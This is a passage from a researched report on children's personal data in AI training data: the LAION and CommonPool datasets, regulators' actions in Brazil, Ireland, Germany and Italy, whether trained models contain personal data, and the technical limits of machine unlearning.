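The GDPR also requires an organisation that obtains data indirectly to inform the people concerned. If that would take disproportionate effort, the organisation may publish a notice instead. Hong and colleagues report that LAION published one, with an email address for removal requests. That may satisfy the law, but parents will not use the address if they don't know their child is in the dataset.

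Erasing a photo from LAION's list is fairly simple compared with erasing its effect on a model. According to datenrecht.ch's summary, *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), by the Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI), concludes that language models do not store personal data, so people can claim rights over a system's inputs and outputs but not over the model itself. The authority added that unlawful training does not automatically make it unlawful to use the model. Other authorities disagree, and the EDPB's later opinion calls for an assessment of each model. The Hamburg paper is about text, and its reasoning may not apply to image generators that can produce near-copies of training pictures. The Hamburg authority does not seem to have taken enforcement action against LAION over the children's photos.

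American state privacy laws cover information about people, as the GDPR does, but exempt much of what is publicly available. In California and Oregon, the exemption applies if a company reasonably believes that the person lawfully made the information public. Hong and colleagues argue that a scraper taking billions of pictures can't reasonably believe this, because it doesn't know who posted them or why. Their argument seems right for the boys in Perth, who published nothing themselves.

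Oregon's law goes further and requires consent before a company uses the personal data of a known child under 13. The researchers conclude that using any child's image from CommonPool without parental consent clearly violates the law. I think that conclusion is too strong, because a developer could reply that it didn't know which pictures showed children. The law would then reward companies for not checking, as COPPA does.

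In Brazil, the law requires a guardian's consent to process a child's data, Human Rights Watch's researcher Hye Jung Han told Fortune (2024). The organisation still considered the protection inadequate. (The country's data protection authority has since acted against Meta over AI training, though not over LAION.)

Australia published a draft Children's Online Privacy Code in March 2026 and expected to finish it later in the year. Human Rights Watch's *Australia School Photos Scraped for AI-Fueled Image Misuse* (2026) calls for an explicit ban on scraping children's photos for AI training. It cites more than 100 reports that Australia's online safety regulator received between January and March 2026 about anonymous accounts misusing pictures from schools' websites and social media. Many involved AI-generated images of children and staff. A ban on scraping for training would address only part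 of this problem, because someone can feed a school photo into an existing model.

### What happened to the models

According to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024), Thiel's report recommended that models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 "should be deprecated and distribution ceased where feasible". Eight months later, Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, the day before LAION released its cleaned dataset. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained. David Evan Harris, a Berkeley researcher, had asked the company a few days earlier why the model was still available.

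Other users had already made copies. In August 2026, Hugging Face still hosted a page labeled as a mirror of the deprecated model, with no connection to Runway. An archive on Hugging Face links to a file identical to Runway's original. The archive's owners say they preserve the file for purposes such as testing old models.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an open-weight model, so anyone who has downloaded its weights can run it on their own computer without contacting Runway. The company cannot disable those copies and has no list of who has them. People can also train the weights further on new pictures, and the resulting models still derive partly from LAION's data.

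Hugging Face could search for exact copies of the model by their fingerprints, as LAION did with abuse images. But the archive also links to a version that stores each weight with fewer digits, which should produce almost the same pictures. Its fingerprint is different, so a search for the original would miss it. Hugging Face also could not find copies on private computers.

An order with the same terms as Kurbo's would therefore have achieved little in August 2024. Runway would have had to delete its own copies and anything it had developed from them, but a court order generally binds only the defendant and people acting with it. Earlier action would have worked better because the number of copies grows with time. Removing the model from popular websites still makes it harder for casual users to find. Midjourney's customers, by contrast, use a model on the company's servers, so the company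 could withdraw it from everyone at once. No regulator appears to have demanded this.

A November 2024 case study by the child safety group Thorn (Partnership on AI, 2024) found that people were still widely using Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make abuse images. Thorn attributed the model's particular risk partly to the abuse images in its training data and partly to its training on both explicit pictures of adults and innocent pictures of children. If the second explanation is right, a developer could not make a retrained model safe by removing only the abuse images, and would also have to remove the explicit pictures of adults or most of the pictures of children.

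### No customer, no consent record and no single defendant

Kurbo, Amazon and Edmodo each controlled the accounts, the data and any models they had built, whereas with a scraped photo that control is split among several parties.

| Party | What it did | What it can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Parent, school or photographer | Posted the photo | The original |
| Common Crawl | Archived the web page | Its archived copy |
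| LAION | Published the caption and link | Its entry in the dataset |
| Runway | Trained the model | Its own copies of the photo and the model |
| Hugging Face and Civitai, another model-sharing site | Hosted the model | Copies on their websites |
| Anyone who downloaded the model | Runs or adapts it | Their own copy |

IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) asks why well-funded companies create and distribute such tools. Each party can argue that another is legally responsible. Hong and colleagues report that when someone found their medical records in LAION-5B and asked for their removal, one of the dataset's creators replied that the website hosting the images was responsible.

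Remedies that rely on accounts also fail when there are no customers. Kurbo could ask parents for the consent it lacked, but LAION and Runway had no email addresses for the parents in Perth. The Edmodo order's exception for authorised data would not help either, because a company that scrapes the web has no consent records to show which photos were authorised. It also does not know the ages of the people in the photos. To find the children, it would have to run age-estimation software on every face in the dataset, which is itself an intrusive use of personal data.

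### Later audits

Companies can check for abuse images before training, and some now do. This is the only stage at which deleting a picture keeps it out of the model altogether. In 2025, Amazon found hundreds of thousands of suspected abuse images in data it had gathered for AI and removed them before training, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026). Amazon's reports came from matching its data against known images of real victims, according to a post at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society.

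*The Work Never Stops* (2026), a report by NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child exploitation, counts 1.1 million reports from Amazon's AI services in 2025, none with information investigators could act on. Child safety officials complained that Amazon had not told them where the images came from. NCMEC received more than 12,000 further reports of abuse images in AI training data. Investigators need a record of each image's source to trace a victim, and a privacy regulator would need the same record to check whether a child's photo came from a children's website.

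As a precaution for ordinary photos, CommonPool's download program blurs faces by default, although users can turn this off. Hong and colleagues checked 100,000 images and found 854 with human faces that the software had missed, 48 of which clearly showed a child under 13. They estimate that it missed faces in at least 100 million images across the full dataset. At the same rate, about 6 million of those would clearly show a child under 13.

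Blurring faces seems to have little effect on how well some kinds of model perform. CommonPool's creators trained CLIP models, which match pictures to text, with and without blurred faces and got similar results. A European regulator could use that finding against a developer who relies on legitimate interest, because blurring is a less intrusive method. The argument would be weaker against the developer of an image generator, because customers expect it to draw faces, but that developer would still have to explain why it needed children's faces.

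## Brazil and Europe: regulators facing generative AI models

Nobody warned the families whose photos ended up in LAION-5B, but Meta announced that it would train generative AI on Facebook and Instagram posts before it did so at scale. This gave regulators in Brazil and Europe a chance to act first, and the disputes were mostly about whose data Meta could use. Italy's regulator dealt with chatbots whose developers had already trained and released them, so it also had to decide what to do about existing models.

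### Brazil suspends Meta's training

Meta's new privacy policy, which allowed it to train AI on users' public posts, photos and videos, took effect on 26 June 2024. Six days later, Brazil's data protection authority (ANPD) ordered it to stop. The order gave Meta five working days to comply and set a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for each day of delay, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). Meta earns that much in under two seconds, so it presumably worried more about open conflict with a regulator in one of its largest markets than about the fine.

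Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* sets out the ANPD's reasons. Meta relied on legitimate interest, the legal basis AI developers mostly use in Europe. The ANPD thought users could not have expected their posts for friends and family, some of them years old, to be used to train AI. Meta had notified Europeans by email and in the app, but it did not notify Brazilians directly and made them go through eight steps to opt out.

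The fourth reason concerned minors. Brazilian law allows companies to process the data of children and adolescents only in their best interest. A company that relies on legitimate interest must record what it took the child's interest to be, how it weighed that against its own, and why the effect on the child is not disproportionate. Human Rights Watch describes parental consent as compulsory for children's data in Brazil, but the ANPD accepts that legitimate interest can be enough if the company passes this test. Meta's policy did not explain how AI training would benefit anyone under 18. According to desinformante's *Nota 004.2024. Decisao da ANPD sobre IA generativa* (2024), the ANPD observed that training AI systems is not in the best interest of children and adolescents, which would make the test very hard to pass.

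Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider. On 10 July the authority upheld the suspension because Meta had proposed safeguards without giving dates or evidence for them. It gave Meta five more working days to certify that it had stopped, accepting that confirming this within the original deadline was "technically unfeasible". Regulators may find a ban on training hard to check, since the company itself could not quickly establish whether it was complying.

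On 30 August the ANPD accepted Meta's compliance plan and lifted the suspension for everyone except under-18s. Meta agreed to notify users at least 30 days before training, make opting out easier for users and non-users, and replace identifying details with codes before training. It started sending the notices on 3 September (Reuters, *Meta to inform Brazilians how it uses their personal data*, 2024), so training could resume in early October at the earliest.

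The ANPD did not explain in its decision how Meta would keep minors' data out of training, or what should happen to any data Meta had used before the suspension. It also did not decide whether legitimate interest is a valid basis for AI training. Its broader inspection of Meta continued.

### X and Grok

X, formerly Twitter, gave regulators no such notice. In May 2024 it began using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. Many users found out in July, when one of them noticed the setting that allowed this, which X had switched on for everyone. In August the Irish Data Protection Commission, X's lead regulator in the EU, asked the High Court in Dublin to stop the training. Within days, X agreed to suspend its use of posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August. The Commission dropped the case on 4 September, when X made that commitment permanent.

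The published terms covered the posts but not any version of Grok that X had already trained on them. They had no separate provision for minors, although X accepts users from the age of 13. The Commission opened an inquiry into the training itself in April 2025 and does not seem to have published a decision. In February 2026 it opened a second inquiry, into sexualised images that people made with Grok, including images of children.

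Brazil's authority went further on minors, banning X on 16 December 2024 from training AI on its child users' data and from sharing that data with others for that purpose, according to Human Rights Watch's *Brazil Bans X from Using Children to Power Its AI* (2024). X had five working days to comply and ten to change its privacy policy. It had already been training on users' posts for months, so the ban probably came too late to protect the children whose posts it had used.

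### Meta's training in Europe and the Cologne ruling

Meta paused its European training plans in June 2024 at the Irish regulator's request. In April 2025 it announced that it would train on public posts and comments by users aged 18 or over, and on people's interactions with its AI. On 21 May the regulator said that Meta had made significant improvements on the regulator's recommendation, and it did not stop the training.

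A German consumer organisation, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, had already asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an emergency ban. The court refused on 23 May 2025, and Meta started training four days later. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's (2025) summary of the court's reasons, the court accepted that developing an AI assistant was a legitimate interest and that Meta had shown alternatives such as synthetic data to be less suitable. It also gave weight to the fact that the posts were already public, that Meta would remove names and telephone numbers, and that users could object beforehand.

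Most of the children affected by the ruling appear in other people's posts. Excluding minors' accounts doesn't protect a girl whose aunt posts a picture of her birthday party. She can't make the post private, and Meta's objection form covers only what a person shares from their own account. According to Mondaq, the court knew that the posts might include data on minors but still found that Meta's interest prevailed, a result that the commentary there expected to draw criticism. BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR* describes the weight the court gave to the EU's ambition to lead the world in trustworthy AI.

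The court's reasoning is weakest on health and other sensitive data, which Article 9 of the GDPR generally prohibits companies from processing. Suppose the aunt writes that her niece is in hospital with diabetes. According to heise online's *Cologne ruling*, the judges thought the prohibition would apply only once the person concerned asked for removal, though they were not entirely sure. They argued that a broader reading would undermine the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, in which lawmakers acknowledged that generative models need a lot of training data (Freshfields, 2025). On this view, Meta could use the post until the girl's parents objected, which they could do only if they knew it existed.

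Paulina Jo Pesch, a law professor at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, criticizes the ruling in *AI hot mess* (2025). Pesch objects that the court relied on a Meta manager's statements without properly scrutinizing them, and did not consider that Meta was training Llama, a general-purpose model, rather than a single feature of its apps. Pesch also points out that Meta does not effectively stop minors from opening accounts with an adult's birth date, so "adults' posts" include some written by children. The court decided the case in emergency proceedings, on a quick review of the evidence, and a full trial could reach a different result.

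A second court was much more critical but did not stop the training either. SOMI, a Dutch foundation, applied to the Higher Regional Court in Schleswig-Holstein on 27 June 2025, a month after training began. The court rejected the application on 12 August because SOMI had known about the plans since April. In Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court (2025), the judges call it obvious that adults' public posts include children's personal data, and say that Meta's safeguards had "by no means effectively excluded" this data from the training set or the model. Because the people who run institutions are adults, the judges also read Meta's announcement as covering institutional profiles, including those of kindergartens, which are among the likelier places to find photographs of small children.

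These remarks did not decide the case, but they contradict the Cologne court on an important point. The Schleswig-Holstein judges thought that Article 9 prohibited the use of sensitive data that others had posted about non-users without consent, and that Meta's interest therefore could not be weighed against the prohibition.

The ruling also shows how short the time for preventive action can be. German courts generally expect an applicant for an emergency ban to act within about a month of learning of the plan. Meta gave 43 days' notice. An organisation that waits to see what the company does may lose its chance of an injunction, so it may have to argue its case before the company has disclosed the details of the training.

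### Italy: Replika and OpenAI

The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, has brought the two best-known European cases against chatbots already on the market. In both, it treated missing age checks and unlawful use of data as separate violations.

In February 2023 the Garante ordered Luka, the American company that makes the companion chatbot Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. Replika was supposedly closed to minors, but it asked new users only for a name, an email address and their gender, and did not block someone who said they were underage. In May 2025 the Garante announced that it had fined Luka €5 million. It found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data, that its privacy policy was inadequate, and that the age checks it had since introduced were still flawed. The Garante also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka had trained the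 model. That inquiry appears to have no published outcome, and it is unclear whether Luka appealed against the fine.

In March 2023 the Garante temporarily prohibited OpenAI from processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. OpenAI restored the service at the end of April after adding a question about age, explaining its use of data for training and offering a way to object. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that the company had used personal data to train ChatGPT without identifying an adequate legal basis, had not been transparent about this, and had no system for verifying ages, which risked exposing under-13s to unsuitable answers. The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media about how ChatGPT works and people's rights, but did not require it to delete or retrain a model.

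OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed. A court in Rome suspended it in March 2025 and reportedly annulled it in March 2026. The Garante had meanwhile passed the file to Ireland, because OpenAI opened its European headquarters in Dublin during the investigation. Three years after the first order, the most prominent European finding that a company trained a chatbot unlawfully therefore appears to have no legal force.

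| Case | When the authority acted | Terms on minors | Effect on existing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Brazil, 2024 | Six days after the new policy took effect | No training on under-18s' data | None ordered |
| X, Ireland, 2024 | Three months after training began | None | None announced |
| X, Brazil, 2024 | Months after training began | No training on child users' data | None announced |
| Meta, EU, 2025 | Before training | Meta uses only accounts registered to adults | Training went ahead |
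| Replika, Italy, 2023–2025 | After release | Age checks | Separate inquiry into training |
| OpenAI, Italy, 2023–2024 | After release | Age checks | None ordered |

None of these authorities ordered a company to delete a model, although the EDPB has confirmed that European authorities can. In Brazil, acting early produced a rule about training data. In Italy, the Garante secured age checks, which reduce the number of children whose future conversations reach a developer but don't change the existing model.

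### When unlawful training affects later use

On the day it dropped its case against X, the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) to explain how the GDPR applies to AI models. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December, the Board described what an authority should examine but declined to give a single answer for all models.

The authority first asks whether the model is anonymous. A model built to provide information about particular people in its training data, such as one that imitates a named person's voice, is not anonymous. Any other model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract a person's data directly from the model or obtain it, deliberately or accidentally, by asking questions. The authority considers all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The model must pass this test for every person in the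 data, so one that reliably gives out a single child's address fails even if everyone else's data is safe.

As evidence, the Board suggests looking at how the developer chose and cleaned its data, whether the training method limits memorisation, what filters the developer applies to answers, and how well the model withstood known attacks, such as attempts to make it reproduce training text. If the developer's records do not support its claim, the authority can find that the developer has failed to show compliance, without extracting any data itself.

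Suppose a developer trained a chatbot on millions of public posts without a valid legal basis, and one of them contained a 12-year-old's telephone number. The Board distinguishes three situations:

1. The model still contains personal data and the developer runs it. The authority decides case by case whether the unlawful training also makes the later use unlawful. If the developer relies on legitimate interest for running the model, the earlier violation counts against it.
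2. The model still contains personal data and another company, perhaps a maker of homework software, uses it. That company must make an appropriate check that the developer did not train the model unlawfully, looking at where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found a violation. The greater the risk to people, the more thorough the check should be.
3. The developer makes the model properly anonymous before anyone uses it. The GDPR then does not apply to running the model, and the unlawful training does not taint its use. If the chatbot later collects pupils' questions, the GDPR applies to those as new data.

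The second situation could matter a great deal, because a developer loses money when customers refuse to buy an unlawfully trained model, even if no regulator orders its deletion. But the check depends on regulators reaching findings that last. A homework company that examined OpenAI's record in early 2025 would have found a €15 million fine for training without a legal basis, which a court has since reportedly annulled.

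In the third situation, the Board's opinion is much more lenient toward developers than the American deletion orders are. Under the wording of the Kurbo order, the company would have to delete the chatbot because it was built partly with children's data. Under the Board's opinion, the company could keep the chatbot if it showed that the telephone number was no longer recoverable, though the authority could still punish the company for the training.

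### Does a language model contain personal data?

Hamburg's data protection authority had concluded in July 2024 that language models do not store personal data and that people therefore have no rights over the model itself. It reasoned that a language model breaks text into tokens, often fragments of words, and learns numerical relationships between them. No single token or number contains information about a particular person, so in Hamburg's view the weights do not contain a record of the girl with diabetes. The authority acknowledged that researchers had made models reproduce personal details, but thought such attacks generally took disproportionate effort.

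The argument about tokens seems weak on its own. A compressed photo also consists of numbers that mean nothing individually, but it still contains the picture. The argument about effort is better, since the GDPR's test depends on the means people are reasonably likely to use. But the result varies between models and between people in the data, which is a reason to test each model, as the EDPB recommends, rather than exempt them all.

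Hamburg's authority apparently changed its mind. Two people who attended the Cologne hearing, one of them on the plaintiff's side, told Pesch that the commissioner abandoned the authority's previous position there, expressed serious concerns about Meta's plans and announced urgent proceedings. The authority had wanted to stop Meta from using Germans' data for at least three months, according to an earlier note by Taylor Wessing (2025). After the ruling, it dropped this plan for the sake of a consistent European approach.

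The Schleswig-Holstein court came closer to the opposite view. Meta had told the court that its model was extremely unlikely to output personal data about private individuals, but had not ruled it out. The court concluded that the model must contain such data, since it could not otherwise produce it. This does not quite follow, because a chatbot can also invent a plausible address that happens to be right. The court's approach is also stricter than that of the EDPB, which asks how likely someone is to obtain the data. A developer able to prove that the chance is "extremely low" might well pass the EDPB's test.

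Courts in copyright cases have disagreed about whether a model's weights contain its training data. In November 2025, a Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics in their parameters, and that the company was liable when simple prompts made the models reproduce them (LG München I, 2025). An appeal is listed. A week earlier, the High Court in London had held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy, because the model did not store the pictures it was trained on. Song lyrics appear on thousands of websites, and models memorise repeated text best. A child's name in one Instagram caption is a much harder case, so the Munich ruling helps a parent only by supporting the principle that weights can contain a text.

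In September 2025, the EU's highest court ruled that data with the names replaced by codes is not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable way of identifying the people. The case was between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, an EU banking authority. Under this ruling, a developer that holds the training files might be processing personal data when it runs a model, while a customer who runs the same model without the files might not be. No court appears to have applied the ruling to a language model.

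The planned GDPR article on AI training would leave the question open. The European Commission's original November 2025 draft would have kept the balancing test, with particular attention to children, and given people an unconditional right to object. That right would be of little use to children who appear in adults' posts if the companies' objection forms still cover only the objector's own account.

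### Checking that minors were left out

Neither Meta nor the ANPD has published figures on how many minors' posts still reached the training data. The rule in both Brazil and Europe depends on the age a person gave when signing up, so it misses minors who gave a false age and children in other people's posts.

In a hypothetical example, a platform has a million public posts, of which 100,000 come from accounts registered to under-18s. Minors with false birth dates wrote another 30,000, and 50,000 posts by adults name or show a child. The platform excludes the first group and trains on the other 900,000. An inspector who compares the training files with the registered ages finds no violations, although 80,000 posts, or almost 9% of the training data, come from minors or are about them.

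If the inspector instead reads a random sample of 1,000 of the remaining posts, about 56 will be adults' posts that name or show a child, and a human reader would recognise many of these. About 33 more will be by minors pretending to be adults, and most of them will look like anybody else's posts. To find those, the inspector would need the platform's evidence of age, such as reports from other users, birth dates that people later corrected, and the predictions of any age-estimation software. Meta had such evidence in the American case, and the states accused it of not wanting to look.

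As with Amazon's recordings, the regulator would need a list of what went into each training run, along with each account's registered age on that date. Before training starts, it could also open test accounts for invented 15-year-olds and publish posts from them, then search the training files for those posts. This would be a simple way to check whether the exclusion works for declared minors, but not for the other two groups.

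Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, has had trouble getting TikTok to establish users' ages reliably. Its 2026 report on TikTok criticised the company for not revising its age checks despite an express warning. TikTok had also offered a feed that people could watch without an account, which it personalised by processing data much as it did for registered users. An exclusion based on registered age can't cover data from people who used the feed without registering.

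The ANPD is now better placed to do such checks. It started with 36 positions and borrowed staff. According to its *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado 2025* (2026), it became a full regulatory agency in September 2025, with 200 new permanent specialist positions and authority to hire 213 people on temporary contracts. It also enforces Brazil's new law on protecting children online, which includes duties on age checks. It could use these powers to ask Meta how the company decides that a post belongs to someone under 18, which the 2024 decision does not explain.

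Excluding adults' posts about children would be harder. Meta could filter out captions that mention a child's age or school, and blur small faces, though it would lose some harmless posts. Neither the Irish regulator nor the Cologne court required this, and the ANPD did not specify whether its ban on using under-18s' data covers such posts. Read literally, the ban should cover them, because a photo of a six-year-old is her personal data whoever posted it.

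## Removing children's data from a trained model

Regulators in Brazil and Europe focused on the data developers could use next, and none of them ordered a developer to take children's data out of a finished model. Suppose a court orders a developer to remove from its large language model everything that came from users under 13. The developer runs a general-audience chatbot with 1,000,000 accounts and trained the model on its users' conversations and on text from the web.

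### Finding the records

About 2% of the accounts, or 20,000, belong to under-13s, but the developer doesn't know which ones, because the children gave false ages or nobody asked. It has software that estimates age from the way people write. Suppose the software flags 95% of the children's accounts and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | 19,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
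| 13 or over | 49,000 | 931,000 | 980,000 |
| Total | 68,000 | 932,000 | 1,000,000 |

The software is right about 95% of the accounts, yet only 28% of those it flags belong to children, because older users outnumber children 49 to 1. A stricter setting might flag 80% of the children and only 0.5% of older users. It would miss 4,000 children instead of 1,000, but 77% of the accounts it flagged would be children's.

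Which setting is better depends on what the developer does with flagged accounts. If it closes them, 49,000 mistakes are a serious problem. If it only excludes their conversations from its training data, older users lose nothing and the developer loses 5% of older users' data, so a court could reasonably insist on the looser setting.

Human reviewers could correct some of the mistakes. Reviewing the 68,000 flagged accounts at five minutes each would take about 5,700 hours, or roughly a year's work for three people. They would read many adults' private conversations and still wouldn't find the 1,000 children the software missed. An executive who had to swear that the company had complied, as Kurbo's did, could not honestly say that all the children's data was gone. The order would have to define a reasonable search instead, perhaps by setting the share of children the software must catch in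 a test. The test, like those of Meta's detection model, would need accounts known to belong to children.

Web text is harder to search than accounts. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that developers don't usually organise training data by the person it concerns. They also ask whether a request to delete someone's pictures should cover only pictures of that person alone, or also family photos, or even photos with the person in the background. Text raises the same problem. An order based on the GDPR would cover a mother's message about her daughter's illness, but software that looks for childlike writing would miss it.

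### Why the developer can't subtract the data

A developer that has a list of the children's accounts can delete the model and retrain it without their data. It would much rather identify what that data contributed and remove that contribution from the existing model.

In the puzzle app, subtracting the first child's contribution does not give the same weight as retraining without that child's record. The record added 0.8, and subtracting that from the final weight of 1.82 leaves 1.02. Retraining on the second child's record alone gives 1.1, because that record adds more when the first has not already raised the weight. In a large language model, each adjustment to the billions of weights also depends on earlier adjustments.

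Researchers therefore define unlearning by comparing it with retraining. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard definition of exact unlearning, under which applying the unlearning method to a trained model must give the same probability distribution over models as retraining without the records to be forgotten. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, such as random starting weights and a random order of examples, so two models trained on identical data would differ a little.

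A looser definition allows the two distributions to differ by a set amount. For every set O of possible models,

P[U(A(D), F) is in O] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D without F) is in O] + δ,

and the inequality must also hold with the unlearned and retrained models swapped. Smaller values of ε and δ mean a closer match. For example, let O contain every model that completes a particular girl's name with her phone number. A retrained model might do this 1% of the time, perhaps because her number also appears in a lawful record. If δ is zero and ε is 0.1, the unlearned model may do it at most 1.1% of the time. If ε is 1, the limit is 2.7%. If ε is 5, the limit comes out above 100%, so the guarantee gives the girl no protection.

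Mathematicians can prove such guarantees for simple models. For large neural networks, methods with proven guarantees tend to make the model much less accurate or require the developer to change how it trains the model, according to Georgiev and colleagues. A developer that unlearns data from an ordinary language model therefore can't tell a court what ε it has achieved.

Even a proof of removal may not cover every way the developer used the data. Suriyakumar and Wilson (2022) showed in *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* that every approximate method published by then failed if the developer had also used the data to choose the model's settings, such as by comparing the performance of several versions. The Kurbo order would probably apply to that use.

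### Training in separate shards

A developer can reduce the computation needed for retraining by planning for deletions before training. The best-known method is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2019) proposed. The developer divides the data at random into shards, trains a separate model on each without sharing updates between them, and combines the models' predictions by voting or averaging. To remove a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. The developer can save a little more time by adding each shard's data in stages, called slices, and storing the weights after each one. Retraining can then start from the weights stored before the record was added.

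The saving depends on how many shards the deletions touch. With S shards, one deleted record misses a particular shard with probability 1 − 1/S. If k records are scattered at random, they all miss that shard with probability (1 − 1/S)^k, so the expected number of shards touched is

S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^k).

With 100 shards, 10 scattered deletions affect about 10 shards, so the developer repeats about a tenth of the training. A hundred deletions affect about 63 shards, and 500 affect about 99. SISA can help when one family asks for its data to be deleted, especially if the developer keeps each account within a single shard. It would not help with an order covering 19,000 accounts. In experiments on simple tasks, Bourtoule and colleagues found that the advantage disappeared once there were more than three times as many deletions as shards. The benefit was greatest when deletions made up less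 than 0.075% of the data, and the imagined order would remove at least 1.9% of the accounts.

Small models trained on small shards are also less accurate. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a single model put the right label among its five best guesses 92.87% of the time. SISA scored about 16 percentage points lower on average when its models voted and about 12 points lower when they averaged their predictions. Its speed-ups on real tasks were also modest. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, 2022) reports 4.63 times for 8 deletions from a dataset of shopping records, 2.45 times for 18 deletions from a dataset of house numbers, and 1.36 times for 39 deletions from ImageNet. *SoK* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that the trade-off between cost and scale remains.

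*IDSISA* (2026) found a more hopeful result when it tested a variant of SISA on 10 types of small picture. Removing all 5,000 pictures of cats affected only two or three of about ten shards. Random assignment would have spread those pictures over every shard, so the experiment must have grouped similar pictures together. A chatbot developer could likewise put every account of doubtful age into a few shards, then discard those shards' models if the accounts turned out to be children's. But the developer would need to estimate each user's age before training, and could then leave the doubtful accounts out instead.

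SISA's guarantee also requires that people's deletion requests not depend on how the model behaves, according to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021). A mother who asks for deletion because the chatbot repeated her son's address would break that condition. The paper restores a guarantee by choosing the shards independently of one another.

None of this helps a developer that trained a single model in the ordinary way. Bogen and colleagues note that nobody can make an existing model such as Meta's Llama 3 compatible with SISA.

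### Replaying the training run

Developers can also prepare for deletion by recording the training run in enough detail to repeat it. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) logged which examples the program used at each step, the random seeds and the size of each adjustment, and saved copies of the weights along the way. To delete records, the program returns to the last copy saved before any of them appeared and repeats the run from there, with a blank in place of each deleted record.

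Abdullah X removed 1,013 of 20,256 text records from the further training of Pythia, an open model, by replaying the training without them. All 2.8 billion weights exactly matched those of a separate run that had also skipped the records. But the replay took 3,136 seconds, only 1.5% less than the original run's 3,183.

The reason is similar to the problem with shards. The program has to restart before the earliest deleted record, so if k records are scattered at random through the run, it repeats about k/(k + 1) of the run on average. That is half the run for one deletion, about 95% for 20, and about 99.9% for 1,013. Deletions near the end require much less repetition. When Abdullah X removed 1% of the records from late in the run of a smaller model, the program repeated only 41% of the steps. A developer could use this by training on doubtful accounts last.

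For the largest model, the log took up 4 megabytes and one saved copy of the model took up 11 gigabytes, so the copies account for nearly all the storage. The log also raises a privacy question because it contains an identifier for every deleted record. Abdullah X suggests replacing these identifiers with coded markers.

The experiments have two important limits. Abdullah X ran each one on a single chip, while developers of leading models spread training over thousands, which makes exact repetition harder. Each run also continued training an existing model, so the method could not have removed anything the model had learned earlier.

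Abdullah X also showed that "the model trained without these records" can mean more than one thing. Leaving a blank where a record used to be gives different weights from moving the other records up to fill the gap, though neither version contains the deleted data. A court that wanted to check a retrained model exactly would have to specify which version it meant.

### Adjusting the weights or filtering the answers

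Most work on unlearning in language models aims to help developers who did not prepare for deletion before training. The simplest approach is to train the model in reverse on the children's records, adjusting the weights to increase its error on them. It is hard to know when to stop, because the error should match that of a model trained without those records, and measuring that directly requires retraining. Stopping too early leaves traces of the records, while stopping too late makes the model perform conspicuously badly on them and may harm its other abilities.

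Georgiev and colleagues used statistical methods to predict how a model retrained without the data would respond, then adjusted the original model to give those responses. On image classifiers, this came close to full retraining with much less computation, and better predictions should improve it further. They did not test the method on language models.

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and block certain answers with a filter. This is quick, and European law sometimes accepts it. In 2019 the EU's highest court required Google to hide certain search results from users in member states, without requiring it to delete the underlying information. But a filter that stops a chatbot from giving out children's phone numbers may need a list of those numbers, so the developer could end up keeping the data that a court had ordered it to erase.

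### Does unlearning do what an order is for?

Bogen and colleagues argue that lawmakers and researchers use "unlearning" for two different goals, removing the influence of particular training data and stopping a model from producing particular content. Achieving one doesn't achieve the other. A filter can block a girl's address while the weights still contain it. A developer can also retrain the model without her records and still have a chatbot that infers her illness from other children's data and details a user types in.

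Bogen and colleagues' clearest example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because people had licensed their own holiday photos from Disney theme parks. A developer that tried to prevent this by removing more pictures would have to decide how many pictures of cartoon mice to remove. Bogen and colleagues add that changing a model does not control what people do with its outputs, and that removing some facts can unpredictably affect answers about others. They doubt that unlearning will ever deliver full legal compliance and want judges and policymakers to accept reasonable efforts instead.

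Yoon and colleagues (2026), as Abdullah X summarises them, would use "machine unlearning" only for deleting specified data and give other names to blocking or editing what a model has learned. This would make orders clearer but would not improve the technology.

The argument is also weaker for children's privacy cases than for copyright, as Bogen and colleagues partly accept. They write that if the problem is a lack of consent, deletion alone may be enough, even if the model can still draw inferences from other people's lawful data. The Kurbo and Edmodo cases were about consent, so the main obstacles to carrying out orders of that kind are finding the records and paying for the retraining.

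### Recovering what a model has unlearned

If a developer adjusts a model's weights instead of retraining it, someone may be able to undo the adjustment. Researchers test this with relearning attacks. They briefly train the unlearned model on some of the forgotten material, or on related material, and measure how much the model recovers. In 2024, Deeb and Roger reported recovery rates above 88% for the best unlearning methods of the time, according to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026).

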